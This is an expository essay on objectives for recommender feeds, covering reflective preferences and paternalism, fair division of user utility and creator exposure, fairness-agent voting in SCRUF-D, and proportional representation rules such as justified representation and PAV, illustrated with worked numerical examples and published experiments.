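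Let r(a) be the reward from the singer and r(b) the reward from calm music, with r(b) the larger. The user values each round at γ times the round before, where γ is less than 1. Accepting the singer every time is worth r(a)/(1 − γ). Refusing once brings nothing in that round, but it tells the algorithm what the user wants and brings calm music from then on, which is worth γr(b)/(1 − γ). Refusing is therefore better when γ exceeds r(a)/r(b). In terms of the user's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), or roughly the number of rounds they look ahead, the condition is

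1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the user has to look more than five rounds ahead to refuse the singer, and if the singer is worth 9, more than ten. Users with shorter horizons accept the singer every time, and their losses accumulate for as long as they listen. However, the feeds that take the longest horizons to correct also cause the smallest losses per round.

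A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance, because users can then state their preference without giving up everything the current item offers. If pressing costs c, and people listen to calm music for a fraction k of the time they listen to the singer, the required horizon falls to

(r(b) − (k × r(a) − c)) / (r(b) − r(a))

With rewards of 10 and 8, k = 1/2 and c = 1, the requirement drops from 5 rounds to 3.5. Shirali's model optimistically assumes that users know how rewarding each item will be. It also assumes that the algorithm knows their strategies, so one refusal can be enough. On real platforms, few people use such controls.

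Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tried giving more of this work to software. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts asks people what they want more or less of as they browse. It then simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm, and inserts and removes videos itself. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, those with the full extension revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those whose version left the initiative to them. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3% of the first group's feeds and 20.3% of the second's. The trial was tiny, but the difference in revisions fits the idea that most people won't steer an algorithm unprompted.

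### The twelve users on reflection

In the earlier example, twelve users share a list with three slots, and the posts with the most approvals are a, b and c. Suppose the seven members of group L still click on all three, but on reflection value b and c at −1 each. Every other approval is still worth 1.

| Post | Approvals | Reflective total |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | 7 |
| b | 7 | −7 |
| c | 7 | −7 |
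| d | 5 | 5 |
| e | 5 | 5 |
| f | 6 | 6 |

The list a, b, c still gets 21 approvals, but its reflective total is −7. Each member of L would have been better off with no list. The best list is now a, f and one of d or e, with a total of 18. A company that counted approvals would record the switch to this list as a loss of three approvals.

Group R also gains, since all five of its members now see a post they approve of. But R gains only because L regrets b and c. If L endorsed them on reflection, a utilitarian would go back to a, b and c, and R would again get nothing. If R regretted d and e as L regrets b and c, the best list would be a and f alone, with the third slot empty.

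### The charge of paternalism

Some platform engineers call any separate judgement of quality paternalistic, and that charge could also be made here. Anwar and colleagues reply that their recommender is meant to give users what they themselves want when temptation doesn't get in the way, without imposing a moral standard of its own. They compare their approach to the libertarian paternalism of Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, in which institutions steer people towards better choices but leave them free to choose otherwise. On this view, a company has to serve either users' impulses or their considered preferences, so ranking by clicks is not neutral either.

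Thaler and Sunstein make a similar point about a cafeteria. Customers take more of whatever the counter displays prominently, so the director can't just give them what they would have chosen on their own. The same is true of a feed, where people mostly see what is near the top. This is a good argument against the view that ranking by engagement doesn't influence what users choose, but it doesn't show that a feed should prioritise what they would endorse on reflection.

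Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people have a rational inner self whose preferences could be served. They argue that economists who correct people's choices for error imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and never explain how this agent thinks. In an experiment they discuss, workers picked a snack for delivery a week later. Those who picked in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier, were more likely to choose a snack like a Mars bar over an apple, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of asking seems a bad reason to choose differently, but we can't tell from the inconsistency whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

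Asking people to reflect may not help, because their judgements about their own lives also shift with what they are thinking about. Someone may rate a documentary above a comedy at lunchtime and reverse the order at night. Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose at the outset between their system and an engagement-based one, and say that users would always choose theirs. This conclusion depends on their assumption that the reflective self makes the choice.

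*The econ within or the econ above* defends the idea of corrected preferences without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, roughly the coherence of a person's attitudes with one another. Coherence is more plausible than a hidden agent, but it may not determine what an algorithm should rank first. For example, a person who resolves to watch less gossip but watches it every night could become coherent by giving up either the gossip or the resolution.

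A narrower defence, based on failures of self-control, seems more promising to me than any general account of true preferences. According to *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously*, a person suffers such a failure if they are aware of an impulse, try to resist it and fail. Helping them serves a goal they acknowledge, so it need not be paternalistic, though economists have paid surprisingly little attention to finding out who these people are. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, thinks this kind of justification covers far fewer cases than Thaler and Sunstein suppose. Many people in the screen-time experiment set limits on themselves, so the number doesn't look small for phone use. But a platform can't work out which posts a person regrets from the fact that they want less screen time. The defence also doesn't cover someone who watches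 cat videos all evening and is content to have done so.

People may also be unable to say in advance what they would endorse. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters. A recommender that kept to her stated wishes would probably not have shown her those series. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes that recommenders learn users' meta-preferences, including how they are willing to let their tastes change. On this view, freezing tastes would be a mistake because people often consent to having them changed.

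*Position* (2026) argues for optimising language models for well-being. It answers the charge of paternalism with explicit user choice, reversibility and transparency, but concedes that some paternalism remains even when users opt in. These safeguards suit a personal feed, where anyone who dislikes the reflective ranking can switch it off. They work less well when people share a list. If only two of the seven members of L regret b, its reflective total is 5 − 2 = 3, which is below the 5 for d. The other five lose a post they would still endorse after any amount of reflection, and none of them can opt out without changing the list for everyone else.

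## The case for a fair division of utility and exposure

A platform that counts reflective utility instead of clicks still maximises a total across users. If group L in the twelve-user example endorses all three of its posts on reflection, group R still gets nothing.

A sum ignores who gets what. Replacing d with c gains seven points from L and loses five from R, and the calculation is the same whether R's members have plenty of other posts they like or none. Creators can lose out in the same way. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, give an example with two users who look only at the item at the top of their ranking. The numbers are each item's relevance to each user:

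| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| User 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Ranking by relevance puts item 1 first for both users, for a total of 1.3. Item 2 gets no exposure, so its creator has no audience, even though its predicted relevance to user 2 is only 0.1 lower than item 1's.

Fair division is the branch of social choice theory that studies how to share scarce goods. Here the goods are places in rankings, and the theory includes objectives that depend on how much each person already has.

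### Products, worst cases and sliding weights

Nash welfare multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. If each approved post again counts as 1, the main options compare as follows:

| List | Utilities in L (7 users) | Utilities in R (5 users) | Total | Lowest | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3 each | 0 each | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b, f | three have 3, four have 2 | three have 1, two have 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
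| a, b, d | 2 each | 1 each | 19 | 1 | 128 |
| a, d, f | three have 2, four have 1 | three have 2, two have 1 | 18 | 1 | 64 |

The list a, b, d has the highest product, 2⁷ × 1⁵ = 128. A single user with nothing reduces the product to zero, which rules out a, b, c. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of logarithms, so raising one user from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another from 10 to 20.

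Nash welfare also doesn't require a company to know whose approval is more intense, because doubling all of one user's utilities doubles the product for every list and leaves the order unchanged. But adding a constant to users' utilities can change the order, so the company does need to know each user's zero point. Suppose all twelve users also get 10 units from the app for reasons unrelated to the list, such as messages from friends. Nash welfare is then 13⁷ × 10⁵ for a, b, c and 12⁷ × 11⁵ for a, b, d. The first figure is about 9% larger, so R loses its slot again.

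Leximin chooses the outcome that is best for the worst-off person. If outcomes tie, it compares the second worst off, and so on. The lists a, b, d and a, d, f both give their five worst-off users 1 each. The sixth user gets 2 under a, b, d but 1 under a, d, f, so leximin chooses a, b, d. It would accept any loss to better-off users for the smallest gain to the worst off.

Generalized Gini functions allow intermediate positions. They sort utilities from lowest to highest and add them up with weights that fall as a person's rank rises:

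g(x) = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎, where 1 = w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0

Equal weights give the utilitarian sum, and putting all the weight on x₍₁₎ gives the utility of the worst-off person. If the five worst-off users have weight 1 and the other seven have weight w, the list a, b, c scores 21w, the list a, b, f scores 3 + 17w, and the list a, b, d scores 5 + 14w. The list a, b, c is best when w is above 3/4, the list a, b, f when w is between 2/3 and 3/4, and the list a, b, d when w is below 2/3. A company using this objective has to state how much less a point counts when it goes to a better-off user.

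All these formulas help R's members as individuals who have little. Whether R is owed a slot as a group is a separate claim.

### Comparing whole distributions

Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, define fairness without fixing any weights. They use the generalized Lorenz curve, which lines people up from worst off to best off and plots the running total of their utilities:

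| Number of worst-off users counted | 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| a, b, d | 1 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| a, d, f | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

One curve dominates another if it is never lower and is higher somewhere. The curve for a, b, d dominates the one for a, d, f, so anyone who cares about the total, the worst off or both should prefer a, b, d. The curves for a, b, c and a, b, d cross at the tenth user, after which a, b, c is higher, so neither dominates.

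Do and colleagues draw one curve for users and another for items. They call a ranking fair, or Lorenz-efficient, if no alternative has a dominating curve for one group and a curve at least as high for the other. In the twelve-user example, every list gives three posts the whole audience and the other posts none, so the items' curves are identical and only the users' curves can differ.

The list a, b, c is fair by this standard because no other list matches its total, even though five users get nothing. The criterion rules out waste but not inequality, which seems a low bar for calling a ranking fair. Do and colleagues leave the choice among efficient rankings to whoever runs the system.

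Some other methods fail even this test. A common approach subtracts a penalty for inequality from total utility, and the system can then reduce the penalty by making better-off people worse off without benefiting anyone. Do and colleagues give an example from dating. One person could match with either of two others, who could match only with that person. Each match benefits both partners equally, so the first person always gets as much as the other two combined. The three can be equal only if they all get nothing. A strong enough penalty therefore drives everyone's utility towards zero, including that of two people outside this group who could have matched with each other.

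Do and colleagues instead maximise

W = (1 − λ) Σᵢ ψ(uᵢ, α₁) + λ Σⱼ ψ(vⱼ, α₂)

where uᵢ is the utility of user i, vⱼ is the utility of item j, and λ is the weight on items. The function ψ(x, α) is x^α when α is positive, log x when α is 0, and −x^α when α is negative. Setting α to 1 gives a plain sum, setting it to 0 gives Nash welfare, and lowering it without limit leads to leximin. As long as both values of α are below 1 and both sides have some weight, an extra unit adds less to W the more its recipient already has. Every ranking that maximises W is then Lorenz-efficient.

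### How exposure ties everyone's rankings together

An item's utility in this model is its exposure. Each position k has a weight bₖ for how much attention it gets. The experiments use 1/log₂(1 + k), which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. A song that is first for one listener and third for another has an exposure of 1.5. With μᵢⱼ for the value of item j to user i,

uᵢ = Σⱼ μᵢⱼ × (weight of j's position for user i)

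vⱼ = Σᵢ (weight of j's position for user i)

Each user's utility depends only on their own ranking, so a company that maximises only user utility can sort each feed separately. This no longer works if W favours items with little exposure, because an item's exposure depends on everyone's rankings. The right position for a song in one person's feed then depends on how many other people have it near the top of theirs.

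Solving for all the rankings at once would involve an enormous number of variables. Do and colleagues avoid this with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which reduces the problem to repeated sorting. It starts with every feed in order of value to the user. It then works out how much W would rise if an item moved up in a given feed. When α is 0 on both sides, this is proportional to

(1 − λ)μᵢⱼ/uᵢ + λ/vⱼ

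The algorithm re-sorts every feed by this adjusted score, blends the new rankings with the old ones, and repeats. This produces a lottery over rankings, so the same person may find an item near the top on one visit and lower down on the next. An item with an exposure of 10 gets ten times the bonus of an item with an exposure of 100. Because uᵢ is in the denominator, relevance counts for more in the feeds of badly served users, so well-served users lose more relevance when the algorithm promotes neglected items.

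### Results on music and on finding contacts

Do and colleagues ran their main test on the listening histories of 1,900 Last.fm users and the 2,500 artists with the most listeners. They measured inequality of exposure with the Gini index, which is 0 when all artists have equal exposure and approaches 1 when a few have nearly all of it. Their method and three others gave users the same total utility when high inequality was allowed. At a Gini index of 0.5 or below, their method gave users more total utility than the others at the same level of inequality.

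That advantage depends partly on how inequality is measured. When Do and colleagues measured it by the standard deviation of exposure, a method that directly penalises the standard deviation did best. Their result for "quality-weighted" exposure, a popular rule that gives each item exposure in proportion to its total value to users, is more telling. On Last.fm, the rule produced a ranking that was worse than one of theirs on both curves. They also prove that the rule can make exposure more unequal while cutting total user utility towards five sixths of what their method achieves.

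A second test concerned reciprocal recommendation, where the users are also the items, as on a dating site. Do and colleagues used data on 13,000 Twitter users and tried to recommend people who would follow each other. A user's utility came both from the people they were shown and from being shown to others. Lowering α from 1 to −5 had these effects:

| | α = 1 | α = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined utility of the worst-off 10% | 120 | 280 |
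| Combined utility of all users | 17,000 | 6,400 |

With α set to −5, an extreme value, the worst-off tenth of users more than doubled their utility, but total utility fell by about 66 units for each unit they gained. Few people would defend that trade-off, though milder settings reduce total utility less. When total utility stayed within 20% of its maximum, the method still helped the worse-off half of users more than a penalty on inequality did.

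Fairness can also require only a very small loss of total utility. In an example from *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026), a site shows one person two possible partners in order, and second place is worth half as much as first. First place is worth 1 to one partner and 0.9 to the other. Always listing the partner who values it at 1 on top gives a total of 1 + 0.45 = 1.45. Alternating between them gives 0.75 + 0.675 = 1.425, which is under 2% less, and neither partner would then want to swap places with the other.

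### Optimising a function with corners

Varying α and λ doesn't reach every Lorenz-efficient ranking. Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, prove that generalized Gini functions do. With Uᵢ for the combined utility of the i worst-off people, any such function can take the form

g = Σᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁)Uᵢ, where wₙ₊₁ = 0

This is a weighted average of points on the Lorenz curve, so choosing the weights means choosing which points matter. A company could put half the weight on the worst-off quarter of users and half on the overall total, which is easier to explain than a value of α. For items, the weights 1, (n − 1)/n, …, 1/n make maximising g equivalent to minimising the Gini index, because total exposure is fixed.

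These functions are harder to maximise because they have corners. Suppose g gives a weight of 1 to the worse off of two users and 1/2 to the better off. If both have a utility of 2, giving either one an extra unit adds 1/2 to g, but taking a unit away subtracts 1. The algorithm therefore has no single slope to follow at a tie, and an objective that favours the worse off tends to push users' utilities towards ties.

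Do and Usunier smooth the corners. Writing h for −g, they replace it with its Moreau envelope,

h_β(z) = min over z′ of [h(z′) + ‖z − z′‖²/(2β)]

which approaches h as β shrinks. Near a tie, the smoothed slope shares out the weights. The two tied users count at 3/4 each, instead of one counting at 1 and the other at 1/2. In general the slope is the nearest point to z/β in the set of all averages of reorderings of the weights (with their signs reversed, since h is −g), and finding it takes little more work than sorting a list. The algorithm lowers β as it goes. Smoothing has a price, since the guaranteed error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, compared with 1/T for a function without corners.

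When Do and Usunier left out the smoothing, the algorithm settled on a worse ranking on Last.fm. On MovieLens, which had film ratings for 15,000 users and 15,000 films, it reached the best ranking with or without smoothing, but faster with it. The algorithm took 5,000 steps on Last.fm and 50,000 on MovieLens, while the 2021 method took 1,000 and 5,000.

On both datasets, the Gini functions beat the alternatives at combining low inequality among items with either high total utility or high utility for the worst-off 25% or 50% of users. Do and Usunier expected this, because in each case their method maximised the quantity they measured. The experiments are good evidence that a platform could optimise such an objective, but they don't show whether people would be happier with the results, because both papers treated predicted preferences as the truth and showed the rankings to nobody. Do and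 colleagues add that the approach depends on comparing utility between users, which proxies such as clicks and likes may not support.

### Fairness concerns as voters

A single welfare function assumes agreement about whom fairness is for. In *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice*, Aird, Farastu and colleagues (2023) found no such agreement at Kiva, a non-profit site where people fund small loans, mostly in developing countries. In interviews, people involved with Kiva gave many competing definitions of fairness, including proportional shares and minimum levels of exposure.

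The researchers' system, SCRUF-D, gives each fairness concern its own software agent. One agent might promote loans to countries that attract little funding, and another loans of a certain size. When a lender arrives, the system first decides which agents take part. Each agent has a score m, between 0 and 1, for how fair recent recommendations have been by its own measure, and a score c for how receptive this lender is likely to be to its concern. In one version, a lottery picks a single agent, with chances proportional to (1 − m) × c. If the country agent has m = 0.4 and c = 0.5, and the size agent has m = 0.8 and c = 0.9, the products are 0.30 and 0.18, so the country agent has a 62.5% chance of being picked. Another version always picks the agent with the lowest m, and a third includes all the agents, weighted in proportion to the same products.

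A voting rule then merges the agents' preferences with the recommender's:

- Rescoring adds a bonus to the scores of protected loans.
- The Borda rule gives each loan points for its place in each ranking and adds them up.
- The Copeland rule counts how many other loans each loan beats in head-to-head majority votes.
- Ranked Pairs also uses head-to-head votes, but gives priority to the largest majorities.

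Because m changes with every batch of visitors, the system can respond to its recent results. Methods that compute fair rankings for everyone in advance cannot, and the people whose lists would have offset imbalances in other people's lists may never log in.

In a test on MovieLens, the protected groups were films by female writers and directors and films not in English. With rescoring and all agents taking part, slightly reducing the recommender's weight improved both fairness and accuracy. Copeland and Ranked Pairs were hard to tune when only one agent took part, because the only voters were then the recommender and that agent, and whichever had more weight won every head-to-head contest.

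Aird, All and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF*, compared the rules on the records of 4,005 Kiva lenders. Rescoring kept the most accuracy and achieved the least fairness, Copeland did the reverse, and the other two fell in between. How agents were chosen usually mattered less, but always picking the agent with the lowest m could backfire. In a simulation, this method kept choosing the agent whose target was hardest to reach, even while arriving users had little interest in the items that agent promoted. The other agent got few turns, although those users would have welcomed its items.

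Aird (2024) extended the system from two agents with the same definition of fairness to three with different ones. Definitions can conflict. For example, showing the same protected loan repeatedly could meet a target for its group but leave every other loan in the group unseen. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) found on three datasets that recommendations can be highly fair to groups but very unfair to individuals. *Integrating Individual and Group Fairness for Recommender Systems through Social Choice* (2025) used a later version of SCRUF-D to pursue both kinds of fairness at once. As group fairness rose, individual fairness rose for some groups but fell for others.

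Aird, Farastu and colleagues also point out that some users may lose more accuracy than others. The system promotes protected items mainly to users who are receptive to them, so more open-minded users get less accurate recommendations, while those with narrow mainstream tastes keep fully personalised lists.

The voters in SCRUF-D are agents rather than the people affected, and one organisation builds all the agents, sets their targets and decides how much the recommender's vote counts. In the Kiva experiment, loans of the protected size made up about 4% of all loans, but their target share of recommendations was 30%. No voting rule can determine which of those shares is right.

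### Is exposure what creators want?

SCRUF-D's experiments and both papers on Lorenz efficiency mostly use exposure to measure what an item gets. Saito and Joachims object that creators care about exposure only for what it brings them. For example, a hiring site could give men and women equal exposure while showing the men for high-paying jobs and the women for low-paying ones. Saito and Joachims propose measuring impact instead, such as clicks, bookings or revenue. They calculate an item's impact by multiplying its exposure to each user by its relevance to that user.

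The distinction matters even in their example with two users and two items. The total relevance of the items is 1.3 and 0.7, so a rule that makes exposure proportional to relevance puts item 2 first for user 2 70% of the time:

| Rule | Impact on item 1 | Impact on item 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
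| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Nash welfare of the items | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Item 2 does worse under the proportional rule than under a random order. It would also do better in item 1's places, where it would get 0.42. Saito and Joachims also question the rule itself, since nobody has explained why exposure should be proportional to relevance rather than, say, its square.

Maximising Nash welfare puts each of the two items first for one user. Both items then do better than under a random order, and neither would gain by swapping. Saito and Joachims prove that maximising Nash welfare never leaves an item worse off than a random order would when only the top place counts. With longer lists, this holds approximately, provided that every item has enough close substitutes.

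They also simulated 100 users and 50 items, with five places per list. When popularity was most lopsided, ranking by relevance gave 80% of items at least 10% less impact than a random order would have. The proportional rule did this to 40% of items, and Nash welfare to hardly any. But Nash welfare gave users less utility than either of the other two methods, and the gap widened as popularity became more lopsided.

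Lack of envy is a less convincing standard for users than for items. As Aird, Farastu and colleagues point out, someone with unusual tastes may get poor recommendations and still not want anyone else's.

If Nash welfare is applied to items, a single item with no audience makes the whole product zero, however worthless that item is. This may be reasonable for job candidates or borrowers, whose livelihoods are at stake. It is much less reasonable for a video site, where most uploads have no claim on anyone's time and a creator could multiply their claims to exposure by splitting one video into ten.

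As a partial remedy, Saito and Joachims propose raising each item's impact to the power of its total relevance before multiplying, so that the obscurity of a post that interests almost nobody hardly affects the product. Compared with the proportional rule, this version produced over 40% less envy in the simulations and reduced users' utility by at most about 4%. But it again assumes that an item's claim should grow with its predicted relevance, and so requires a decision about how fast.

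## The case for proportional representation in what is shown

Nash welfare gives group R a slot because each of its members has little. Proportional representation instead bases the group's share on its size. R makes up five twelfths of the audience, so it should have about five twelfths of the visible slots, just as a party with a fifth of the votes should have about a fifth of the seats in a parliament.

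Unlike many elections, a comment section has no parties to show who belongs together. A platform may not know its users' politics or religion, or may face legal limits on using them. The groups that matter also change from one thread to the next. Revel and colleagues contrast an article about New York City's budget with one about a basketball game between the Celtics and the Knicks. They therefore define groups using only the approval profile. A cohesive group is any set of users who all approve of at least one common post.

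### A claim for every large enough group

If n users share a list with k slots, there is one slot for every n/k users. A cohesive group of that size therefore seems to deserve at least one post. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, turned this idea into a formal requirement, justified representation (JR). Let Aᵢ be the set of posts that user i approves of, and W the list of k posts shown. W satisfies JR if there is no group of users G such that

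|G| ≥ n/k, and ⋂_{i in G} Aᵢ ≠ ∅, and Aᵢ ∩ W = ∅ for every i in G

In other words, no group of n/k users can agree on a post while every one of them approves of nothing on the list.

In the twelve-user example, the threshold is 12/3 = 4. The five members of R all approve of d, and none of them approves of a, b or c, so the list a, b, c violates JR. A list fails JR if any post has at least n/k supporters who approve of nothing on the list. The list a, b, f still leaves two members of R with no post they approve of, but two is below the threshold, so the list satisfies JR. It has 20 approvals, the most of any list that satisfies JR. The price of JR is the best score attainable without the requirement divided by the best score attainable with it, here 21/20 = 1.05.

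One argument for JR is that a violation gives a group good reason to break away. Any four members of R could claim the one slot their numbers entitle them to, put d in it, and all be better off than with a, b and c. Aziz and colleagues prove that a list satisfies JR exactly when no group of at most n/k users (rounded up) could gain in this way.

JR can also always be satisfied by picking k posts one at a time, each time taking the post with the most supporters among users who don't support any post picked so far. If a group still had a valid claim after k picks, each pick would have served at least n/k new users, so all n users would already have been served, including that group.

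The requirement is weak, since only one member of a group has to approve of something on the list. A stronger rule, that every member must approve of something on the list, can be impossible to satisfy. *Proportional Rankings* (Skowron, Lackner and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with six users, three posts and a list with two slots. Each post has three supporters, one of whom approves of nothing else. All three groups of supporters reach the threshold of 6/2 = 3, but whichever post is left out, one of its supporters approves of nothing on the list.

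Two stronger versions of JR apply to larger groups of ℓ × n/k users who agree on at least ℓ posts. Proportional justified representation (PJR) requires the list to contain at least ℓ posts that somebody in the group approves of. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires at least one member to approve of ℓ posts on the list. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve of the same two posts, the other two users approve of one post each, and there are three slots. The procedure above would show one of the popular posts and both of the others. This satisfies JR because every user approves of something on the list, but it gives two thirds of the list to 2% of the users. PJR and EJR both require the list to include both popular posts.

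Checking whether a given list satisfies EJR is computationally hard, but *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation* (2017) gives an efficient way to construct one that does. Even EJR constrains short lists only loosely. L has seven members and would need eight to be entitled to two of the three slots, so the list a, d, e satisfies EJR although it gives the larger group only one post.

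### Proportional approval voting

Proportional approval voting (PAV), which Thorvald Thiele proposed in the 1890s, resolves such cases by giving less weight to each additional post on a list that the same user approves of. A user who approves of j posts on the list adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j to its score, and the rule chooses the list with the highest score.

| List | Approvals | Satisfies JR? | Users with nothing | PAV score |
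|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 21 | No | 5 | 12.8 |
| a, b, f | 20 | Yes | 2 | 14.5 |
| a, b, d | 19 | Yes | 0 | 15.5 |
| a, d, f | 18 | Yes | 0 | 15.0 |
| a, d, e | 17 | Yes | 0 | 14.5 |

PAV selects a, b, d, as Nash welfare does. The weights make the result proportional. When separate groups each agree on their own posts, a group's next post adds the group's size divided by the number of posts it would then have. L's second post adds 7/2 = 3.5 and its third adds 7/3 ≈ 2.3, while R's first adds 5. Nash welfare falls to zero when a single user has nothing, but the PAV score doesn't.

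Aziz and colleagues prove that proportional approval voting (PAV) always satisfies extended justified representation (EJR), and that no other sequence of weights starting at 1 does. Large groups can crowd out small ones if later posts count for more than under PAV, and get too little if those posts count for less.

Finding the best list under PAV is computationally hard, so Thiele also proposed a sequential form that adds one post at a time. In the example, it starts with a, which has seven approvals (b and c would do equally well). The scores for second place are 3.5 for b, 5 for d and 4.5 for f, so d comes next. For third place, b still scores 3.5, ahead of f at 3 and e at 2.5. The result is the same three posts, in the order a, d, b. Sequential PAV has a weaker guarantee than PAV, since it always satisfies JR on lists of up to five posts but can violate it on longer ones.

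### Why the order matters

JR and PAV treat a list as a set, but people read from the top and stop at different points. If a platform displays PAV's choice in the order a, b, d, someone who reads two comments sees only comments that L likes. Skowron and colleagues therefore want every initial segment of a ranking to be proportional. Their example is a search for "Armstrong", where 50% of users want Neil, 30% Lance and 20% Louis. If each Armstrong has 100 results and the engine ranks them by approvals, half the users find nothing they want in the first 100.

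They define a group's justifiable demand on the top k places as

min(⌊αk⌋, λ)

where α is the group's share of users and λ is the number of posts on which all its members agree. A quarter of users who agree on three posts can demand one of the top four places, two of the top eight and three of the top twelve. In the twelve-user example, R can demand one of the top three places and two of the top five. It has no claim on the top two, because five twelfths of two is less than one. The order a, b, d is therefore acceptable by this measure, although a, d, b serves R sooner.

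A ranking meets a group's demand if its members approve, on average, of at least that many posts in the segment. Sometimes no ranking can meet every demand, as in the example with six users, and deciding whether one exists is computationally hard. Skowron and colleagues compared practical methods on 315,500 sets of preferences, mostly artificial. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one group's demand went unmet, for three of their six types of data:

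| Method | Real preference data | Users and posts as points on a map | Two uniform groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 9.8% | 79.5% | 82.9% |
| Serve as many new users as possible | 42.6% | 91.3% | 69.8% |
| Sequential PAV | 5.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Sequential, with weights that halve | 4.9% | 17.3% | 12.1% |
| Phragmén's rule | 6.0% | 42.7% | 0.2% |

Phragmén's rule divides a load of 1 for each post among its supporters, and always adds the post that keeps the largest individual load lowest. It did well, as did both sequential methods and a version of sequential PAV that builds the ranking from the bottom up, and none of the four ever gave a group less than half of what it could demand. The method that serves as many new users as possible did badly because it orders posts arbitrarily once everyone has one.

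Among the good methods, the best choice depends on the data. Halving the weights (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) gives small groups a stronger proven guarantee. If a quarter of users agree on one post, the average member of that group will see one approved post within at most 16 places, compared with a proven limit of 128 for sequential PAV. But halving sometimes failed to meet the demands of groups as large as 88% of users, whereas sequential PAV always met the demands of groups above 67%. Ranking by approvals guarantees nothing to groups smaller than half of users.

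Later work extends the idea to other kinds of input. In *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025), users submit full rankings, and if a quarter of them submit the same ranking, the final order should agree with it on about a quarter of all pairs of posts. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) considers the case where the system knows only some of the participants' attitudes, and suggests a scoring function that could produce a proportional ranking.

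### What representation costs

These rules make representation the whole objective. Most platforms also want to rank for something else, such as engagement or civility. Revel and colleagues, who worked mostly at Meta, therefore keep whatever score f the platform prefers and add JR as a constraint:

maximise Σ_{i in S} f(i) over lists S of k posts that satisfy JR

The price of JR depends on the score f, and it has no upper limit if f ignores approvals, as a classifier that rates the text of a comment does. Suppose the audience consists of k groups of n/k users, each with one post that only its members like. JR then gives every slot to those posts. If the classifier scores them all near zero and some other post highly, the price can be arbitrarily large.

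If a post that nobody approves of always scores zero, requiring JR lowers the highest achievable score by at most a factor of k, the number of posts in the list. The top-scoring post then has at least one supporter, and Revel and colleagues prove that some list satisfying JR includes it. That list scores at least as much as its top post, and no list of k posts can score more than k times that post's score. Some scoring rules reach this limit, including one that rates each post by its lowest approval rate in any of several opposing groups. With ten slots, JR could therefore reduce the score by nine tenths in the worst case. For a plain count of approvals, the worst-case factor grows only in proportion to √k, as Edith Elkind and colleagues had shown earlier.

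The price is much lower when opinion falls into a few camps. Suppose users divide into γ groups, each of which agrees on at least one post, and γ is smaller than k. One such post per group gives everybody something and leaves k − γ slots for the highest scorers. Whatever the score, the price is then at most

k / (k − γ)

With two groups, this bound is 1.25 for ten slots and about 1.04 for fifty. For the twelve users and three slots it is 3, far above the actual 1.05, so it is too loose to be informative for very short lists. Real groups are rarely unanimous, but Revel and colleagues obtain a similar bound when the members of each group have noisy copies of one ranking. That bound holds with high probability and approaches k/(k − γ) as the noise shrinks.

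Finding the best list that satisfies JR is computationally hard in general, so they use an algorithm called GreedyCC, which has two stages:

1. While some post has at least n/k supporters who have nothing yet, add the post with the most such supporters.
2. Fill the remaining slots with the posts that have the highest scores.

In the twelve-user example, the first stage adds a and then d, and the second adds b. The resulting list gives every user at least one item they approve of. It has 19 approvals, so its price is 21/19, or about 1.11, which is higher than the true price of 1.05. Prices measured with GreedyCC are therefore upper bounds on the true price of JR.

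### Ten questions about campus protests

Revel and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from Remesh, a service on which people answer questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers. The data came from two sessions in the summer of 2024, each with about 300 Americans, on campus protests and the right to assemble. For each of ten questions, the researchers used each of three scores to choose eight answers, with and without GreedyCC. The scores were the number of approvals (engagement), the lowest of the approval rates among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants (diverse approval), and a rating by Google's Perspective classifiers for qualities such as respect, nuance and reasoning.

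| Score | Users with nothing, without JR | Users with nothing, with JR | Lists that satisfied JR anyway | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 18% | 5% | 3 of 10 | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 15% | 4% | 5 of 10 | 1.06 |
| Text classifier | 5% | 2% | 10 of 10 | 1.12 |

The text of the paper gives 1.18 for the classifier, but its figures for the ten questions average 1.12.

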